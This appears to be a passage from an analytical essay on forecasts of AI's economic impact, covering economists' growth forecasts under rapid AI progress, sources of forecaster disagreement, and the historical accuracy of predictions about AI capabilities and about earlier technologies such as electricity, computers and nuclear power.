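Most of the rapid scenario's benchmarks are at the level of the best humans, not far above it. In this scenario, a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, adapt it into a film and negotiate the contracts, while other agents run the publishing house as well as a highly competent chief executive would. Robots can wash up and fix the plumbing in any home, faster and more reliably than most people. This goes well beyond LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, but matching a great novelist and a good chief executive does not make a machine far more capable than a large organisation of people.

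The exception is research, where AI that finishes years of work in days or weeks and invents new cancer cures would be close to superintelligence. Respondents also had to choose the best match, so someone who expected full superintelligence by 2030 could only choose the rapid scenario. A forecast for that scenario therefore covers everything from AI that barely qualifies to AI far beyond the description.

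The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the *beginning* of 2030. Economists' 3.3% forecast therefore covers years when AI is still approaching the rapid scenario's abilities, so it is weak evidence of how those abilities would affect the economy.

The forecast for 2045–2049 is a better test, because by then AI that could do years of research in weeks would have had about 15 years to improve itself and spread. Anyone who thinks such AI would soon become superintelligent should have included superintelligence in their answer. But respondents were free to assume otherwise, and their assumptions differed. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 however slowly it progressed before 2030. Another expected abilities to "more or less plateau" at some point. The 3.5% figure is therefore a forecast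 for a world that might well contain superintelligence, but it does not show what economists would forecast if they had to assume it.

### What 4% growth would mean by 2050

Karger and colleagues calculated the size of the US economy from the economists' median forecasts, assuming that growth changes steadily between 2030 and 2045. Output in 2050, adjusted for inflation, would be $54.7 trillion under rapid progress, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. At 2.5% growth, an economy takes about nine years to grow by 25%, so under rapid progress the US would reach in 2050 the output it would otherwise reach in about 2059.

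If the economy grew 4% a year for the full 25 years, it would reach 2.7 times its 2025 size. At 2.5% growth, that would take about 15 years longer. The experts' combined forecast gives about 2.5 times, because growth starts at 3.5% and reaches 4% only at the end. The AI experts' path gives about three times.

These gains are large by ordinary standards but small given what the machines in the scenario can do. Growth of 4% would match the postwar boom, and output per person would rise faster than it did then because the population is now growing more slowly. But the machines can do a decade of research in a few months, and two decades later the economy is only 9 to 15 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

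The totals also depend on growth between 2030 and 2045, which the growth questions left out, so the low medians for the late 2040s don't rule out a boom in the 2030s. Suppose growth is 3.3% until 2030, jumps to 8% for ten years as businesses adopt AI, and then settles at 3.5%. A forecaster who expected this would give exactly the economists' median answers, but the economy would be 3.6 times its 2025 size by 2050 instead of 2.3 times. At least one economist had something similar in mind, explaining that growth in 2045–2049 would be low if businesses had finished adopting AI by then.

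### Why so little acceleration?

The reason economists gave most often was that new technologies take decades to spread. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took a long time to raise productivity much. One pointed out that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. This respondent expected AI to spread faster, but still thought companies would need time to reorganise and deal with regulation.

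Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, because it mostly postpones growth. It could even raise growth in those years if most businesses adopt AI then.

Economists gave several other reasons:

- Trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration could cancel out part of the gains.
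- Data centres need chips and electricity, and someone has to build the power plants and robots first.
- Many uses of AI barely register in GDP, and cheaper services, such as medical diagnosis, may even reduce the value it records.
- If most of the gains go to a few rich owners, other people may not have enough money to buy what AI can produce.
- Very fast progress could itself cause unrest, mass departures from work or a catastrophe.

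Some of these reasons fit the rapid scenario badly. An ageing population matters less if robots can do the work of the people who retire, and the scenario includes robots that can handle any factory task. The shortage of power plants is a more convincing reason for 2030 than for 2050. Respondents may have found it hard to imagine the scenario in full, or may not have believed it. Karger and colleagues also suspect that some respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

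The last reason, unlike the others, implies that the effects could be enormous. The median counts only central forecasts, so it can leave out extreme outcomes. One economist, who expects a very large effect of one kind or another, put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more and entered growth of −100% for that case. The same economist described the best case as "material utopia for all" and entered growth of 20%.

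### What economists disagree about

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had compared published forecasts, argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mostly about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues used variance decomposition and concluded that it is mostly about the economic effects.

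Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The researchers first turn each person's forecasts into two bell curves, one for growth overall and one for growth under rapid progress. The overall curve must be a mixture of rapid progress and everything else, so the two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress imply a forecast for "slow or moderate" progress. The researchers then pool everyone's forecasts and divide the total variance by source.

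Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

On average, they give rapid progress a 25% chance. A supplies four fifths of that probability, so the pooled forecast for rapid progress is mostly A's:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6

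The same method gives 2.24 for slow or moderate progress (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4). The gap between the scenarios is 5.36 percentage points.

**Disagreement about pace** depends on how far apart the two probabilities are and how much the scenario matters. Each forecaster is 15 percentage points from the average of 25%, so this part of the variance is:

0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65

**Disagreement about effects** is how far apart the growth forecasts are within each scenario. It comes to 0.64 for rapid progress (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) and 0.04 for slow or moderate progress (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²). Weighting these by the probability of each scenario gives:

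0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19

The total variance is 6.05, and most of the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. For this invented pair, disagreement about pace matters more than three times as much as disagreement about effects. For the real economists it is the other way round:

| Share of the total variance in growth forecasts | Invented pair | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
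|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |

In forecasts of economic growth, economists' disagreement about AI's effects is more than 50 times as large as their disagreement about the pace of AI progress, but both are small compared with the uncertainty each economist reports. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects makes up about 40% of the variance, so economists differ more over participation than over growth.

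Economists who were more optimistic about AI's abilities forecast only slightly higher economic growth. Those who gave rapid progress an above-average chance forecast overall growth of 2.6% to 2030, and the others forecast 2.2%.

This finding depends on how much the economists expect rapid progress to change growth. The formula for pace multiplies the disagreement about it by the squared gap in expected growth between scenarios. That gap is more than 5 percentage points for the invented pair but only about 1 point for real economists. If economists on average think rapid progress would barely change growth, disagreement about its probability has little effect on their growth forecasts. If a group disagreed just as much about pace but expected 20% growth from rapid progress, pace would account for a much larger share.

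"Disagreement about effects" also includes disagreement that has little to do with advanced AI. About two thirds of it comes from the combined slow and moderate category, where economists may disagree about immigration, trade or whether progress will be slow or moderate. The part from the rapid scenario alone is still about 20 times as large as disagreement about pace. Some of that part may be disagreement about the AI itself, since two people can read the same description and imagine very different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it makes little difference, because respondents' written explanations describe broadly similar machines.

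The result is also about differences among economists. When Sacher and colleagues compared Anthropic's staff with the US public, the gap seemed to come mostly from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Both findings can be true, because few of the economists expect progress as fast as Anthropic's staff do.

### As important as electricity, with ordinary growth

LEAP's experts think AI will probably matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, yet their median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s is only 3.0%. These views are compatible because the growth of the past century already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers. A new technology of the same importance might only keep growth at its usual rate. Consistent with this, economists expect that by 2050 AI will add about as much to yearly growth in total factor productivity as the computer boom of the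 late 1990s did.

The higher levels are harder to reconcile with the growth forecasts. The same panel gives a 35% chance that AI will match the impact of agriculture or the rise of humans by 2040, but the median expert gives only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed about 6%. Some panellists must expect AI to transform society without making the economy grow much faster, or expect the fastest growth to be over by then. Others may not have compared their two answers, which they gave in surveys two months apart.

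GDP could also miss much of what the forecasters have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's later LEAP surveys asked about other effects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health and happiness, and describes a possible ten-year jump in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly. Such a jump would be one of the largest changes in human history, even if the economy grew at only 4%.

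## Have forecasts of AI's abilities been too high or too low?

The most famous early forecasts of AI were too high, sometimes by decades. Since about 2022 most forecasts have been too low, although some groups have been about right and some company leaders have predicted advances too early. These forecasts concern what AI can do by a certain date, so they are only indirect evidence about the size of its effects, but any estimate of those effects has to start from an estimate of how capable AI will be.

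### Early predictions

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool human judges 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. By 1985 they could do very little of it, and funding and interest soon collapsed in one of the field's "AI winters".

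Simon's forecast is famous because it was bold, but many of his colleagues were more cautious. Most respondents to Donald Michie's 1972 poll did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The best-known quotations therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Two predictions were often fifty years apart.

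According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away, and the data gave this some support. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years away. A date in that range is close enough to make the work seem important, but too far off for the predictor to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

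Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts and laypeople made nearly identical predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared among both the experts and the laypeople. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

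Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and only 8% for more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, 47% and 20% for futurists, and 13% and 50% for everyone else. The groups are small, but their predictions seem to differ. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that working on AGI makes people optimistic.

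The database also contained 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. All 15 were too early, but this was inevitable, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be shown to be too early but not too late. The median predicted date in the database was 2030, and it stayed the same when AI Impacts, in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, cleaned the list and cut it to 65 predictions. It is therefore too soon to say whether the typical prediction was too high or too low.

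Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best at tasks that they repeat often and that give them quick, clear feedback, but nobody gets feedback on the arrival of a machine that has never existed. Progress that needs a new idea is also harder to predict than progress that needs only money and hard work. They noted that mathematicians seldom even try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

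### The Persuasion Tournament

Later forecasting projects used narrower questions with definite answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants also debated one another, because the institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

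By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the results concern AI's performance on well-known tests. The table shows how likely each group had thought these four results were.

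| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results in the table had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who underestimated that would probably underestimate all four, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

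The experts may have done better on these AI questions because they expected faster progress, rather than because they knew the field. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups scored almost equally.

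Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had likewise concluded from older cases that models do better than expert judgement.

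The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about AI than the others, so short-run accuracy did not help show whose views on long-run risk to trust.

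Some of the remaining questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by the time forecasters began asking when AI would solve another.

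The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2023 thought AI would have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind in 27 years, or around 2050. They expected AI to be able to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals in 22 years. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

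Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. After 88 hours they had proved that a smooth flow can develop a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast. Seventeen hours later, another model had put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

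The researchers' forecasts were even further off than the dates suggest. Grace and colleagues had told them to count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI achieved this task in September 2026, so it arguably became feasible by about September 2025, roughly two years after the first survey and nine months after the second.

The agents built on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to construct infinitely fast flows from an endless series of layers. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, but the prize requires a smooth one. The agents found a way to make it smooth. A rival team using AI had proved closely related results, and the two sides dispute part of the credit. These facts do little to make the forecasts look more accurate, because mathematicians also build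 on earlier work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked LEAP panellists in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters gave similar figures. The experts' forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

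But the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. For the Poincaré conjecture, this took seven years. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't count by 2027 and might not count by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland said this was why he gave only a 2% chance for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030. The panel's 20% therefore partly reflects how quickly its members expect the institute to accept a solution.

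The rule can't explain everything, however, because it hardly affects the forecast for 2040, and the median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would not even have helped to solve a problem by then. Panellists with low forecasts often wrote that current AI could not make deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that it would need an entirely new design. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year to a year and a half away. He was right to within about two months, although another company reached a solution first.

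Other forecasters were also too cautious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median date was December 2035. The question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by the end of 2027.

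### Coding, mathematics tests and revenue

LEAP's members also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 they forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of that section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

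That result is less precise than it sounds. As a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved only one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. By this count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could do. (Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.)

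In October 2026 Todd compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Most forecasters had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

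Todd's own forecasts as a LEAP member did only a little better. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. The first was to assume that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow part of the way back to its earlier trend. The second was to treat test scores as if they rose in a straight line, which is how people who know about a trend can still underestimate it. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects two more points every year will predict 12% four years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 64%. Doubling can't continue past 100%, but it is often the better guide for a new and difficult test.

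### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

The best counter-evidence comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents found the survey through social media or a newsletter. They expected far faster progress than most researchers do, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2030.

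| | When the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
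| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasts were too low on two of the other tests and too high on one. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

OpenAI's announcement of o3 while the survey was open helped the forecasters. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Without that announcement, the survey would have looked like another large underestimate.

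The survey's forecasts were most clearly too low for revenue. Its starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this may be because people can agree about how fast test scores will rise but disagree about whether high scores bring HLMI any closer. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who generally expect rapid progress, did well, with Jonas Vollmer ranking 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th out of 413. They did worst on questions where they had expected too much.

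Company leaders have made some of the most visible overestimates. By August 2026 the website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the four were about 2025: Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The fourth was AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.

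The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can be wrong only by being too early. The annual State of AI Report makes less dramatic predictions, mostly for the year ahead. By its own grading, 33 of 69 came true and another 13 partly did. Todd found that company leaders' recent timing was only slightly off, as what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

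### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the boldest detailed forecasts. It describes how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027, and predicts that AI's impact over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Its many specific predictions make it unusually easy to check.

In February 2026 two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the world needs about three years to cover what the scenario covers in two. Some of the results were:

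- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the leading company in the scenario did.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was helping to begin with.

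The AI Futures Project arrived at 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. If each prediction gets equal weight instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Both are higher because nearly half the predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

The gap has since narrowed. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was now speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, its authors' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The conclusion relies on a rough estimate by METR, so it is less certain than a revenue figure.

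The authors graded their own work, but they published the predictions in advance and the criticisms are specific. A pace below 100% doesn't show that their central forecasts were too high, because they chose 2027 as their single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were later.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and four as still open or too early to judge. It rates the prediction that freely available models would fall behind as clearly wrong.

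### Are the resolved questions a fair sample?

Most of the large underestimates come from mathematics, programming and exams. In these fields a person or computer can check an answer quickly, which makes it easy to measure progress and to train AI to improve. Epoch AI says that even RE-Bench's tasks, which are meant to resemble AI research, are much tidier than real projects, where there can be millions of lines of code and many jobs to do at once. Few of the resolved questions concern robots, management or work whose quality becomes clear only after years, so we can't tell from these results whether forecasters also underestimated AI in those areas.

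People also tend to create tests that the best current AI does badly on, and companies then work to raise their scores. AI will therefore improve faster on a sample of these tests than on a random sample of human tasks. In the tournament, by contrast, the physical technologies improved much more slowly than people had expected.

Questions about when AI will reach a milestone can reveal underestimates much sooner than overestimates. If a forecaster expects AI to reach a milestone in 2050, the forecast is clearly too low as soon as AI reaches it in, say, 2026, but nobody can count it as too high until 2050. The Millennium problem is one of these cases, and it stands out partly because many other long-range forecasts are still open. Questions about AI's score on a fixed date avoid this bias. The AI Digest survey asked such questions, and its errors went both ways, although the largest were underestimates.

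These problems weaken the case that forecasters underestimate AI in general, but there is still a strong case that most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated how fast it would improve at technical work with checkable answers. That mistake is significant even if it doesn't extend to manual work, because research and programming are the abilities AI would most need to accelerate its own development.

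It suggests that forecasters may also give too low a probability to rapid progress in the next few years. For the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, correcting this would change surprisingly little. Treated as one person's views, their 14% chance of rapid progress and their growth forecasts for the late 2040s (3.5% in that case, 2.5% overall) imply growth of about 2.3% without it. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then raise the overall forecast only to about 2.9%:

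0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 2.9

The economists would have to change their view of how such capable AI would affect the economy to reach a much higher figure. None of the resolved questions tests that view. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but the AI of 2026 is still well short of the AI in the rapid scenario.

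## Have forecasts of technology's effects on society been too high or too low?

Forecasters have mostly expected too much of new technologies outside computing and communications, but have sometimes expected far too little of technologies within those fields. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Technical experts did little better than anyone else. So even someone who forecasts AI's abilities well may be wrong about their effect on the economy.

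### How reviewers scored old forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The four best forecasts included pervasive business use of computers, while the four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power.

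About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggests this is because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Kay (1998) notes in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* that trends were a poor guide in other fields. Anyone who projected the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

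Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability between 17% and 83%. They must have thought each of the 100 innovations on their main list was more likely than that, yet fewer than half of the 100 came true.

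Other reviews have produced very different scores, partly because they count different things as success. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1994 and 2006. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did.

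In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 and found an average of 76%. They asked whether a working system existed by 2020, gave partial credit, and deliberately ignored how widely anyone used it. A forecast would therefore pass their test but fail the other one if the technology arrived fifteen years early. Forecasts about information again scored higher (87%) than forecasts about physical equipment (65%).

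Fye and colleagues found that forecasters expected technology too soon about as often as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. Carie Mullins, a co-author, later extended the work to 1,055 checked forecasts. Trend-based and short-range forecasts again did best, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

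These percentages are weak evidence. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins to do a further study of long-range forecasts, then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. As Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, old forecasts seldom come with probabilities, and reviewers rarely have a simple rule to compare them with, so a score of 45% could be good or bad. Many forecasts are also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

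Reviewers disagree even about the same forecaster. Dan Luu puts the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil's predictions at 7%, while Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

A review of past forecasts starts from a list of predictions, so however well it grades them, it misses technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of the whole literature. Because reviews still count the technologies that people expected and never got, forecasters may look more prone to overestimate than they are.

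### Electricity: a large effect, forty years late

Electric motors were driving some factory machinery by the early 1880s. In 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Only 3% of homes had electric light that year, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Anyone judging electricity by its measured effects in 1900 would have been disappointed. Devine (1983) calculated that the motors' share of factory power had reached about 78% by 1929.

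David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why the benefits of electric motors took so long to appear. In a steam-powered factory, a big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which left the building and the work much as before.

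The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, build lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a usable steam-era factory to do this. Most waited until power from central stations became cheap, after about 1914, and until the investment boom of the 1920s made new factories attractive.

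The effect on productivity was abrupt. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to other prices in a decade, so firms had a strong reason to get more out of each worker.

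Total factor productivity across the whole private economy rose by about 22% in those ten years, or 2% a year, which is roughly twice the recent American rate. So in the decade when electricity transformed manufacturing, the economy as a whole did very well by ordinary standards, but its growth was far from explosive.

### Computers: a late boom that ended

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers for decades, yet US productivity was growing more slowly than before they started. In *Computer and Dynamo*, Paul David replied that the computer, like the dynamo, was a general-purpose machine, and that economists puzzled by its small effect should look at how long the dynamo had taken to raise productivity.

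In 1999 David and Wright saw signs that faster productivity growth was coming. They were right, though it had already begun. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then fell back to about its old rate and stayed there while smartphones and cloud computing spread through the economy.

Both sides of the 1987 argument could therefore claim some support. The benefits were late, as David said, and it was wrong to conclude from Solow's remark that computers did nothing for productivity. But the boom lasted less than a decade, and computers did not permanently raise the economy's growth rate, at least in the official figures.

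### Nuclear power: an effect that never came

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". (Historians dispute whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which was then a secret project.) Commercial reactors were running within a few years, but electricity did not become nearly free. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Most of the cost comes from building the plants, which became more expensive over time in many countries.

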